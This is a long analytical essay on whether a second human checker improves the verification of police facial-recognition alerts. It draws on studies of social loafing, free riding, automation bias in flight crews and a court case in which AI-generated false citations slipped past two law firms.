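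The collapse at six guards comes from subtracting a fixed amount from each guard's effectiveness each time a guard is added. If Bunn instead multiplies it by 0.85 each time, each reduction is smaller than the last, and total effectiveness peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards, then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 per cent and stays there. Bunn finds multiplying more plausible because so many sites employ large numbers of guards, but notes that there are no public data on the true curve. Effort might even rise with the number of guards. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expects that a larger force would be more willing to fight.

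Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that keeps hiring guards until it feels secure. Shirking alone made the site wasteful but did not stop it from reaching the security it wanted, whereas infiltrators among the guards did stop it. The shirking result depends largely on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55 per cent of normal, however many colleagues there are. With that floor, enough hiring always makes up for the loss, but Sagan's version has no floor, so hiring more guards does not always do so.

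Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a backup exists. He applies it to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both the main and backup rubber seals in a booster rocket. Senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but changed their minds when an official reminded them of the backup seal. Others blame pressure to launch on time or a culture that had come to accept known faults, so the case alone does not prove Sagan's point.

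A police force could lower the software's threshold too far because two officers will check every alert. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Corsight software, lowering it from 60 to 45 increased the false alerts from two to 48. One officer who misses 30 per cent of false alerts would pass fewer than one of the two on average, while two such officers checking independently would pass about four of the 48. The extra false alerts would probably be easier to spot, since the faces are less alike, but the force could easily lose more by lowering the threshold than it gained by adding Baker.

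Real cases seldom show which of these things went wrong. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because its makers had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. If each reviewer had even a 5 per cent chance of noticing the fault, and their misses were independent, the chance that at least one would notice it was over 99 per cent. Norman suspects that the reviewers relied on one another and that fewer people would have done better. But they may instead have worked hard from the same misleading drawings, in which case fewer reviewers would have missed the fault too.

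In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguishes between failures that spread from one component to the next and failures that share an outside cause. If Adams wrongly answers "yes" and Baker confirms the match because he saw her answer, her mistake has spread to him. Hiding her answer would make no difference if the shadow on the jaw misleads them both, because the cause is outside them.

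### Why a sensible person might check less

Sagan assumed how much effort falls. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives it from each person's interests. Everyone in a team looks for the same error, and if they all miss it, everyone pays the same penalty, *B*. Care is tiring, so each person weighs the penalty against *c*(*q*), the cost of getting their own miss rate down to *q*. This cost climbs ever more steeply as *q* approaches zero. If *e* is the chance that a match is false, Adams chooses her miss rate to make

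*e* × *q*(Adams) × *q*(Baker) × *B* + *c*(*q*(Adams))

as small as possible. The more Baker catches, the less often her own care makes any difference, so the less of it is worth her while. Baker reasons in the same way about her. Cheng proves that when neither can gain by changing, each misses more than they would alone. This is free riding, or benefiting from other people's work without doing one's share.

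The pair may still miss less than one person would. According to Cheng, that depends on how quickly extra care becomes easier as a person relaxes. If a 1 per cent rise in someone's miss rate reduces the effort needed for a little more care by over 1 per cent, relaxing further soon stops being worthwhile, and the pair misses less than one person. If it reduces that effort by less than 1 per cent, both people keep relaxing and the pair misses more. The table shows the results of Cheng's equations under three assumptions about how much effort care takes, each scaled so that one officer alone would miss 30 per cent.

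| Cost of care, *c*(*q*), times a constant | Each officer in a pair misses | The pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*q* − 1 | 45% | 20% |
| −ln *q* | 55% | 30% |
| 1 − *q* − ln *q* | 61% | 37% |

In the top row, each halving of the miss rate takes twice as much effort as the one before. In the middle row, every halving takes the same effort, and free riding exactly cancels the benefit of a second officer. Each officer then catches 45 per cent of errors, the break-even rate found earlier for people who catch 70 per cent alone. The bottom row adds further effort for every extra error caught, so even careless checking is a chore, and the pair does worse than one officer. Nobody has measured which row best describes checking faces.

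In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian reaches the same result as the middle row for any system whose reliability depends on the sum of people's efforts. Adding more identical people doesn't change reliability, because they split the same total effort. If people differ, the one with the most to gain relative to the trouble it takes does all the work. Varian also shows that reliability stays the same or falls when the second person can see how much effort the first made, since the first may do nothing and leave the job to the second. This last result applies only loosely to two-person verification, because at the station Baker would see at most Adams's verdict, not how hard she looked.

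Real officers are unlikely to calculate like this, but Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue that taking poor care is often rational and that safety backups can encourage it.

Free riding in Cheng's model depends on the shared penalty. Suppose a supervisor instead penalised each officer for every false match he or she confirmed, whether or not the other caught it. Baker's carefulness would no longer affect Adams's penalties, so she would work as hard as she would alone, and Baker would do the same. If their misses were independent, the pair would again catch 91 per cent.

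## Social loafing and individual accountability

In Cheng's model, two officers stop free riding once each bears the consequences of their own mistakes. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin tested a milder form of individual accountability. Participants checked an automated process less often when they thought a partner was also checking it, but more often when they expected feedback on their individual performance. The experiments used small groups and a simulated chemical plant, so they are better evidence that loafing happens than of how much it would impair the work of a pair of police officers.

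### Why people try less in a pair

The usual explanation of loafing is the collective effort model, which Steven Karau and Kipling Williams published in 1993 with a review of 78 earlier studies. In this model, people work hard on a group task only if they believe their own effort affects what the group achieves (SIU, 2020).

The model builds on a more general theory of motivation. According to *Social loafing and expectancy-value theory* (Shepperd and Taylor, 2001), effort depends on whether people think trying harder will improve their performance, whether they think a better performance will change the outcome, and how much they care about the outcome. Baker may doubt that staring at a blurred face for another minute will help, or he may not mind who gets stopped. He could have either problem when working alone. Having Adams as a partner weakens the link between his performance and the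 outcome, because his care makes a difference only when she has missed something.

That link can be very weak. In the Metropolitan Police's figures for 2024–25, an officer checking alone could have prevented a mistake in only ten of the 2,077 alerts. If Adams had caught seven of the ten, Baker's care would have mattered in only three, or about one alert in 700. Even without calculating this, Baker can notice that he and Adams nearly always agree and that his own check seems to make no difference.

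Cheng's free riders respond to how good their partner really is, but in the collective effort model, Baker responds to how good he thinks Adams is. If he overrates her, he will reduce his effort more than her record justifies.

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a Berlin study of people who inspected circuit boards after a robot, lists four conditions that make loafing worse: nobody can evaluate each person's contribution, the task seems unimportant, the partner is good at it, and one person's work duplicates another's. A police force can do little about the last two, because a second check is meant to duplicate the first and no force would choose a bad first checker to keep the second one alert. But it can evaluate each officer's work individually and try to persuade officers that the checks matter.

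The log names both checkers, but to evaluate Baker, a supervisor also needs to know what he answered and whether he was right.

### What else changes when people work together

A colleague can also make people work harder. *Lean back or lean in?* describes social facilitation, in which people do simple, well-practised tasks better when others are present, as when someone jogs faster because another runner has come into view. Both facilitation and loafing may affect Baker if Adams sits next to him, since the first comes from having company and the second from sharing the result. People may also compete if everyone can see who did what.

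Social compensation means working harder because a partner seems likely to do badly. If Baker knows that Adams has just come off a night shift, he may study the pictures more closely than he would alone, provided he cares about getting the answer right. The collective effort model can explain both this and loafing, since a tired partner leaves more mistakes for Baker to catch. A pair's average effort can therefore hide a good deal of variation, since some people work less with a strong colleague and others work more to cover for a weak one.

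Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and it can occur without a human partner. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested students individually on a simulated flight task. Those with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of them.

If two officers check an alert carelessly, that is not by itself evidence of loafing, because someone working alone with the machine may also be complacent. To detect loafing, researchers must compare pairs with individuals who use the same machine. Only the pairs can loaf, so any extra drop in their effort is due to having a partner.

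### Two people watch one automated plant

The Berlin experiments make that comparison. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes the set-up in most detail. Each participant plays an operator in a chemical plant's control room and does three jobs on one screen. They do mental arithmetic to order chemicals, open and close valves in the right sequence to change the coolant, and monitor an automated system that runs a set of reaction chambers.

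Every few seconds the automated system displays a diagnosis of one chamber, such as "temperature high", and the action it is about to take. The participant can let the action go ahead unchecked or click on two readings that show whether the diagnosis is right. If the readings contradict it, the participant switches the chamber to manual control. The researchers count a full cross-check only when someone opens both readings. Participants can't know whether the diagnosis is right without opening them, so the clicks are a fairly direct measure of effort. Participants also have to attend to the other two jobs, which gives them a reason to skip checks.

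In a 2007 experiment by Domeinski and colleagues, people who believed that a partner was monitoring the same process made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and were more likely to miss a failure, according to a summary by Cymek and colleagues. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same among 46 participants.

Neither experiment compared a pair's combined work with one person's. That comparison would have been difficult anyway, because people working alone checked so much that a pair had little room to do better.

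In 2016, Cymek and colleagues randomly assigned 36 participants, all but one of them students, to work on a monitoring task alone or with a partner. Partners met at the start and sat next to each other with a wall between their screens, and the researchers told them not to talk. To make the teamwork feel real, each had to wait for the other to type in a network address before practice could begin. The instructions said that only the team's performance would count, and that if one partner found an error, both would get credit for it, although the other would receive no alert.

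The session lasted about 48 minutes and included 144 diagnoses, all of them correct. Cymek and colleagues left out failures on purpose, because real systems of this kind rarely fail and people learn to trust them, so the experiment measured how often people looked rather than how many errors they caught.

| | Full cross-checks, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
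| Each person in a pair | 84.56 | 59% |
| The pair together | 125.00 | 87% |

For the pair's total, a diagnosis counted as checked if at least one partner had opened both readings, which suits a unanimity rule.

As the session went on, people working alone made slightly more checks, perhaps because practice made them quicker, while people in pairs made slightly fewer, so the gap between them grew. Pairs clearly outperformed single operators for the first eight minutes or so, but had almost no advantage for most of the remaining time. If the trend continued for a whole shift, a second checker would look more useful in a short trial than in daily work, but a 48-minute session is too short to show whether it would continue.

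People in pairs knew from the instructions that they were not solely responsible for the monitoring. Yet on a questionnaire, they reported about as much motivation as people working alone, felt about as accountable for the result, and rated their performance about as highly. They loafed, but with little sign of diffusion of responsibility. With a four-point scale and 36 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Even so, if a sergeant asks Baker whether he is doing his best, Baker may sincerely say yes while loafing.

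### What a sample of 36 can show

The drop in each person's checks was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but the difference between a pair and one person was not (*p* = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues suggest that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person, but their averages point to a smaller loss.

Someone working alone made 78 per cent of the possible checks. With *p* = 0.78 in the break-even formula from the previous section, a pair beats one person only if each partner keeps up more than

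(1 − √(1 − 0.78)) / 0.78 ≈ 0.68

of that rate. The participants kept up 84.56 / 112.28, or about 0.75. They loafed, but not enough to make the second person useless.

One person working alone checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses. If both partners had checked as often as people did alone, and had skipped diagnoses independently, each pair would have checked about 137, or about 25 more. The second partner actually added about 13, so the best estimate is that loafing removed roughly half of the benefit of adding a second person.

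Partners tended to skip different diagnoses, which reduced the loss. If each had checked 59 per cent at random, a pair would have been expected to cover about 119 diagnoses, six fewer than the pairs did. With so few pairs, the difference may be due to chance.

The estimate is very uncertain. A 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the test statistic that Cymek and colleagues report, runs from about 6 fewer checks than one person makes to about 31 more. The interval contains zero, so the result was not significant, but it also contains 25, the full benefit of a second person who doesn't loaf at all. The result is therefore not proof that two people check no more than one.

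It is also unclear how Cymek and colleagues counted the pairs. Their test compares two groups, so its degrees of freedom should equal the number of cases minus two. They report 34, which implies 36 cases. That is right for comparing 36 individuals, but if half of the participants worked in pairs, there were only 18 single operators and nine pairs, which makes 27 cases and 25 degrees of freedom. They may have entered each pair's total twice, once for each partner.

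Double counting would not change the averages, but it would overstate the sample size and make the interval too narrow. If pairs varied as much as single operators did, a test with nine pairs would give an interval from about 10 fewer checks to 36 more. That would further weaken the evidence both for and against pairs doing better than one person.

### What happens when people expect feedback

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments of the same kind, in which the automation did fail. People who worked with a partner and believed that only the team's result would count found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the partners' results were no better than one person's.

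A one-quarter drop in each partner's detection rate cancels the benefit of an independent partner only if the task is easy. By the break-even formula, people working alone would have to find about 89 per cent of the failures. If they found fewer, loafing alone cannot explain why pairs had no advantage, and either partners also tended to miss the same failures or chance played a part. At the station, Adams and Baker each catch 70 per cent of false matches when working alone. The same drop would leave each catching about 53 per cent, but together they would still catch about 77 per cent if their misses were independent.

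Another set of pairs in Cymek's experiments did the same work but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. Each member checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone, so these pairs did better than one person. Manzey and colleagues had already tried this in 2013 with a third group, who knew that the researchers would track each person's monitoring and report back to them. Expecting this feedback reduced loafing in that experiment.

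These results are the best evidence that individual accountability can restore the benefit of a second check, because only the instructions differed between groups, while the partner, machine and work stayed the same. The results also show that partners in the other groups could have done better, since people who expected feedback did so under the same time pressure.

But the participants only had to keep believing in the feedback for one session. Adams and Baker would work together for months, and would presumably stop expecting feedback if none came. The researchers also knew which diagnoses were wrong, whereas a police force often doesn't know which of its officers' decisions are wrong. It may discover that a match was false when officers stop the man and check his passport, but if Baker wrongly rejects a true match, the wanted man walks away and nobody learns of the mistake. A force that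 gives feedback only on wrongful stops would teach its officers that rejecting a match is always safe.

Feedback also restored performance only to the level people would have reached alone, so it would have done little to help Adams and Baker tell the two brothers apart.

All these experiments come from one university and use much the same task, so they could share a weakness that researchers elsewhere would notice. Loafing also does not appear in every task. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people packed cotton balls into gift bags, either alone or with a human or robot partner. They packed as many bags with a partner as without one and made no more mistakes. Onnasch and Panayotidis suspected that their measures were too crude or that the teamwork did not feel real enough.

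### A robot that checks first

The software at the station has examined the two faces before Adams sees them, so it could be considered her partner. *Lean back or lean in?* tested whether people loaf when they work with a machine. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and for how long.

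Some students worked alone. The others received pictures of boards on which a robot arm seemed to have marked the defects, and had to find any it had missed. They had watched the robot move over a tray of boards, and they could hear it while they worked. The robot inspected nothing, and the researchers had chosen the marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but left out five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

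Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while students working with the robot found 3.30. Both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each picture and spent equally long on it, with the time falling from about 19 seconds to about 11. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The paper's explanation is that students working with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

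A force could not detect this kind of reduced effort even if its logs recorded times. The logs would show that Baker had the picture open for eleven seconds, but not that he wasn't paying attention to it.

It is doubtful that the students were loafing, that is, trying less because a partner shared the task. Those who worked alone encountered an unmarked defect in about one picture in four. Those with the robot encountered none in the first 240 pictures, so they had good reason to stop expecting one. They might have done just as badly if the marks had come from software that nobody described as a partner, in which case "complacency" would be the better word. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving two groups identical marks and telling only one group that it was part of a team.

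The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.029, but its test statistic, a *Z* of −1.83, corresponds to about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test. The lower figure seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had registered their prediction in advance, but five defects and 42 students provide little data.

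Even with less attentive students, the human and the robot did well together. The robot correctly marked 91 of the 96 defects and the students added 3.3 on average, for a combined total of about 98 per cent if the students left the correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 80 per cent. The comparison favours the robot because the researchers chose its accuracy, but it shows that a check can still be worth having when it loses some of its quality.

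### Feeling accountable and being told to be

Experiments with pilots suggest that telling police officers they are accountable for their verdicts may not be enough to reproduce any benefit that individual feedback has in a laboratory. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave wrong information. They made some pilots accountable for their performance and not others, but found no significant difference between the two groups.

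In an analysis done afterwards, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

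These comparisons do not show that feeling accountable causes people to check more, so they do not establish that a force should make its officers feel accountable. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, or pilots who remembered checking a great deal may have inferred that they had felt responsible. Only the accountability that the researchers imposed can show whether accountability causes checking, and it had no clear effect on the pilots.

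Two differences could reconcile that result with the Berlin experiments. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that a researcher's instruction adds little, whereas a student at an imaginary chemical plant starts with nothing at stake. The experiments also addressed different problems. In Berlin, people made less effort because they had a partner, and the promise of feedback offset that loss. Mosier and colleagues were trying to reduce automation bias, and a pilot who trusts the computer may believe that following it is the responsible thing to do. Police officers probably fall between the students and the pilots, since they have professional pride but may check hundreds of alerts without seeing a consequence.

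Mosier and colleagues also noticed that pilots, when explaining their decisions, remembered cues that had never been there. If Baker later swears that he compared the ears, he may be sincerely mistaken. A force that holds officers to account by asking them to justify their verdicts afterwards could reward convincing explanations even when they are inaccurate.

How accountable people feel also depends on their position in the sequence of checks. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, gave people a routine error-checking task and varied their position in a system with backups. Such a system could strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on the status of the backup, and accountability could lead people to work longer and more accurately. At the station, Adams might relax because Baker checks after her, or Baker might take more care because he checks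 last. If they receive the alert at the same time, neither is the backup, though each can still treat the other as one. Later experiments have studied second checkers who can see what the first checker did.

### Errors planted on purpose

To give officers fair feedback, a police force needs matches whose correct answers it knows. Airports create equivalent tests for baggage screeners through threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag, and the screener has to press a button on spotting it. The screener then sees a message that the threat was fictional or that they missed one. Because the airport knows where every fictional threat is, it can score each screener separately.

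The station software could do something similar by pairing a volunteer's face with a photograph of someone who looks like him. Suppose the Metropolitan Police had mixed 40 such false matches into its 2,077 alerts. Each officer would have faced 50 false matches in the year instead of ten. False matches would have made up about one alert in 42 instead of one in 208, so an officer would have had more practice at rejecting them and less reason to assume the next alert was right.

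Forty planted matches would give only a rough score. If Adams caught 28 of them, or 70 per cent, her true rate could easily be anywhere from 56 to 84 per cent. This precision is enough to identify an officer who confirms everything, but not to rank Adams against a slightly better colleague. Pooling the figures over several years, or across a whole team, would make them more useful.

Planted matches could also measure loafing directly. The force could send some to officers who believe they are the only checker and others to officers who believe they have a partner. Dividing the second group's catch rate by the first's would give *k*, the quantity on which the break-even formula depends. If both partners saw the same planted matches, the force could also count how many both missed and calculate the correlation between their errors. With separate measures of loafing and shared mistakes, the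 force would know which to work on.

The scheme has risks. If the planted faces are easier to tell apart than real false matches, good scores will give the force false confidence. If officers can recognise a planted match by its lighting or image quality, they will learn to look for those cues instead of comparing the faces. The software must cancel each planted alert before anyone acts on it, or the exercise could cause the kind of stop it aims to prevent. Officers who expect planted matches may also reject more true ones. With 2,067 true alerts in a year, each additional percentage point of wrongful rejections by one officer would let about 21 more wanted people go.

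### Invented citations at two law firms

Two-person checks have begun to matter for generative AI too, because chatbots can produce plausible but false text. *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), a sanctions order from a federal court in California, describes how false legal citations passed through two law firms representing a client who was suing an insurance company. A lawyer at one firm, Ellis George, used AI tools to generate an outline for a brief and sent it to lawyers at the other, K&L Gates, who used it in the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before they filed the brief.

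About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge the court had appointed to handle the dispute, found the arguments persuasive enough to look up the decisions. When he could not find two of them, he emailed the lawyers. K&L Gates sent back a revised version that omitted those two citations but still contained about half a dozen of the other AI errors.

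This case may involve loafing, but the order doesn't establish that. The lawyers at K&L Gates may have thought that their colleague had done the research properly, while he may have expected them to check it, but the order contains no finding about what either side assumed. Identifying loafing also requires comparing how people act when they share a task with how they act alone, and this case shows only the shared task. The same lawyers might have skipped the checks on a brief they had written themselves, because they were busy or out of habit.

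The case also differs from two-person verification because the lawyers at K&L Gates did not know that AI had produced the outline, and they did not ask. Adams and Baker know that each alert comes from software and that their task is to verify it. Someone who reasonably believes that a colleague has read a set of court decisions may trust him without slacking. That excuse is weaker for the second version of the brief, which the lawyers submitted after Wilner warned them that something was wrong.

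The case also cannot show how often second checks fail. If K&L Gates had caught the false citations, the court would not have imposed sanctions or issued the order. Mistakes that a colleague corrects rarely leave a public record, so a collection of court orders would overstate how often second checkers fail.

Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle" and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with each liable for the whole sum if the other did not pay. He struck out the briefs but did not punish any individual lawyer, because he found their apologies and admissions of fault sincere. In Cheng's terms this is a shared penalty, which leaves each person some reason to hope the other will do the checking. Wilner still expected it to deter lawyers, since no lawyer wants to lose a client's case over an invented citation.

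## Why two people can make the same mistake: evidence from flight crews

Individual feedback can stop Baker from leaving the work to Adams, but it can't help him with a match that would fool him even if he worked alone. If Adams is fooled for the same reason, the officers have made a common-cause error, in which one flaw misleads everyone who relies on the same material. Adams and Baker rely on mostly the same material: the two pictures, the alert and perhaps a similarity score.

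People can make a common-cause error without speaking to each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on correlated errors in AI forecasts, describes AI advice as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source. If the source is wrong, they may all reach the same wrong answer and each believe it is their own.

Psychologists at the University of Illinois at Chicago, with funding from NASA, tested whether a second person protects a flight crew from the mistakes of an automated aid. The second person made no significant difference. Training people about automation bias reduced one kind of error, but by less than half.

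### What extra care cannot fix

Suppose that in 10 of every 100 false matches, a shadow hides the only feature that differs between the two faces, so nobody can catch the error from the pictures. Each officer also misses 20 of the remaining 90, independently of the other officer. Each officer then misses 30 in all, as in the earlier examples, and about 14 get past both officers: the 10 with the shadow and about 4 others.

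If both officers took enough extra care to halve their misses on the 90 clear matches, about 11 in total would still get past them. Adding a third officer would give about the same result. But if the force installed a second camera that showed the hidden feature, only about five would get through, even if the officers took no more care than before. The camera helps more because it removes the cause of error that the two officers share.

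A shared cause can also mislead people who have all the evidence they need. Baker may see a likeness because the software's result led him to expect one, or he may not study the faces at all because the software has already produced an answer. In the second case, more care would help if he used it to study the faces instead of rereading the score. The Illinois experiments mostly concern this second case, since the participants always had accurate instruments in front of them.

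### One student and an unreliable aid

In the first experiment, mentioned earlier, students with an automated aid overlooked many of the events it failed to announce. Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that their other instruments were always right.

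Each student dealt with 100 events over eight flights. The aid was right about 88 of them, silent about six and wrong about six. The table shows how many events of each type the average student handled correctly. On the silent events, Skitka counted any response as correct, since pressing even the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something.

| | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
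|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other two figures from the total.)

The students did better overall with the aid than they would have without it, but their errors shifted to the events on which it failed. On average, they followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

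This clustering weakens a second check even if the two checkers have no effect on each other. A hypothetical pair of these students would fail on an event only if both members did. A student with the aid failed on about 11 events in 100, so a pair would fail on about 1.3 in 100 if those failures were independent. When the three types of event are calculated separately, the figure rises to about 3.8, even though neither student has slackened or seen what the other did. For students without the aid, the same calculation gives about 3. The aid cut each student's errors by nearly a third but slightly raised the number that a pair would share.

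The students guessed that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so they weren't following it because they thought it was nearly perfect. Those who felt that it let them "off-load" responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The effort students reported did not correlate significantly with their errors, but the Berlin experiments on loafing found that people's ratings of their own effort are a poor measure of it.

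### Two students and the same aid

The second experiment compared 48 two-person crews with 48 students working alone. They flew four flights on the same simulator, and the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each crew, Skitka randomly chose one student to be the pilot, who worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and also worked through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Skitka told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

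Overall, the 96 crews and solo students averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six. Having a second person did not significantly affect either. In the journal version of the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick write that teams and solo performers were "equally likely" to make both errors. That claim is too strong, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none.

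Given the spread of the scores, the average number of omission errors had to differ by about 0.7 between the 48 crews and the 48 solo students to be statistically significant. If students working alone missed about 1.85 of the six events, or 31 per cent, a second watcher who was equally good and fully independent would have cut that to about 0.6. The experiment would have detected an improvement that large more than nine times out of ten, but it would have missed an improvement half that size more often than not. The calculation for commission errors gives similar results.

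The result is fairly strong evidence against the simple assumption that a second person catches 70 per cent of the errors the first one misses, but weak evidence against a modest benefit, such as catching one extra error in three.

The co-pilots also had less chance to help than Baker would, because they had sums to do and couldn't press a button themselves. A co-pilot who saw that a gauge contradicted the aid had to say so before the pilot acted, and the pilot had to listen. Baker only has to check the match, and under a unanimity rule his "no" is enough to stop the police from acting. But the co-pilots had a reliable gauge to consult, while Baker may have only two pictures that the software paired because they look alike.

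### Loafing or a shared mistake?

The crew experiment could be evidence that the same machine misled both crew members, but it could equally be evidence of social loafing. The simulator recorded what each crew did, not how carefully either member checked.

Suppose the crews and the solo students both missed exactly 31 per cent of the silent events. At least three explanations would fit that result. The pilot and co-pilot may both have watched as carefully as they would have alone, but missed the same events because both were waiting for the aid to alert them, which is a correlation of 1 in the earlier formula. Their misses may instead have been independent, with each relying on the other and missing 56 per cent, since 0.56 × 0.56 is 0.31. Or the co-pilot may have been too busy multiplying to watch at all, while the pilot carried on as if alone.

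The Berlin experiments avoided this problem by counting each person's checks. An experiment could distinguish the three explanations by recording where each crew member looked and giving the co-pilot a private button to report anything odd. It would also show how often the pilot made an error even though the co-pilot had noticed something odd.

One of Skitka's later studies offers a clue to how an individual decides whether to trust a computer. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine plane when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each with a stated reliability for the computer and the gauges. They mostly trusted whichever source was more reliable, and had no significant preference when the two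 were equally reliable.

Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they don't check the other evidence, not because they check it and then dismiss it in favour of the machine. If that is right, two crew members can make the same error because neither has looked at the gauge, and anything that made one of them look would help. But the students in this study were reading a story, without having to operate a joystick or work under time pressure. They also knew the exact reliability of each source, which made their choice much easier than a real pilot's.

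Individual students differed from the average. Many leaned somewhat towards the computer, and many others leaned as far towards the gauges. A crew with one of each might share fewer mistakes than a crew of two who both favour the computer. Skitka didn't test mixed crews, and a police force would have to find out which way its officers leaned before it could form mixed pairs.

### Training, orders and prompts

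The crew experiment also compared three ways of preparing people for an unreliable aid. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they must. The third group was also told to verify everything, and learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

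The group with ordinary training averaged 3.84 commission errors out of six, the group instructed to verify averaged 3.31, and the group taught about automation bias averaged 2.59. Training about the bias cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training, but the instruction to verify did not reduce them significantly. No form of training significantly affected omission errors.

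The evidence for the training is weaker than Skitka's reported statistics imply. Skitka reports an *F* statistic of 12.80, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. But the averages and standard deviations in the same report imply a value of about 3.8 if each group contained 32 crews and solo students combined. The overall effect is still significant at that value, with a *p*-value of about 0.03. Skitka also reports that the bias training led to fewer errors than the order to verify, but a gap of 0.72 errors could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

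The result on commission errors matters more for the station. People can check an instruction from the aid when it arrives, and they can do the same with an alert about the man in the grey jacket. Omission errors are harder to avoid because nothing prompts a check. Someone has to keep watching for an unannounced event throughout the flight, and knowing about automation bias doesn't make that less tiring.

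This gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that providers help people to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But the trained group still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. They had also just heard the explanation, whereas Baker may have had his training a year ago. Skitka also told them what to do about the problem, which goes beyond making them aware of it.

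Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and it had no significant effect. One likely reason is that the word appeared next to both right and wrong instructions, so people couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt. A provider who met the Act's requirement by printing "Please check carefully" on every alert would be doing much the same thing.

### Professional pilots without a comparison group

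Students on a simple simulator may behave differently from professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka's main collaborator, ran a parallel study with professional crews at NASA's Ames Research Center and published it with colleagues in 2001. According to Skitka, automation bias was a problem in these crews too.

Every crew in that study had two members, and there was no matched group of pilots flying alone. The study can therefore show that two trained pilots sometimes follow a wrong instruction together, but not how much the second pilot helped. If crews made an error on half of the occasions, solo pilots might have erred no more often, or they might have erred three times out of four, in which case the second pilot helped a great deal.

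Mosier's earlier experiments, which tested pilots alone in simulated flights, are a poor substitute for the missing group because any difference between the studies in the pilots, the simulator or the events would look like an effect of the second person. The student experiment is less realistic, but it is the only one of the two that compares crews and individuals under the same conditions.

### Why airline crews divide the work

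Someone from the aviation industry might object that none of this resembles a modern cockpit, where two pilots divide the work rather than both watch the same gauges in case one misses something. One flies the plane, and the other monitors the instruments, runs the checklists and handles the radio. Both have trained to work as a crew, whereas Skitka's students had only a short briefing and a five-minute practice.

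Airlines call this training crew resource management. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a NASA paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, traces it to the 1970s, when engines and airframes had become so reliable that crews caused most new accidents. One plane ran out of fuel. Another crashed after a single faulty landing gear indicator distracted its crew from flying the plane, which is a good example of a common cause.

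Pilots trained this way expect to make mistakes and look for them. Earlier generations had to appear nearly perfect, so they tended to play down their errors. Pointing out a mistake, whether a colleague's or one's own, is now part of doing the job properly.

In a technique called "verbalize, verify, monitor", a pilot announces an action before taking it, for instance by saying "I intend to turn right" while taxiing at an unfamiliar airport. The other pilot checks that a right turn matches the route the controllers have cleared, and says so. Then both check that the plane does what they intended. Crews use the same steps when they change autopilot settings.

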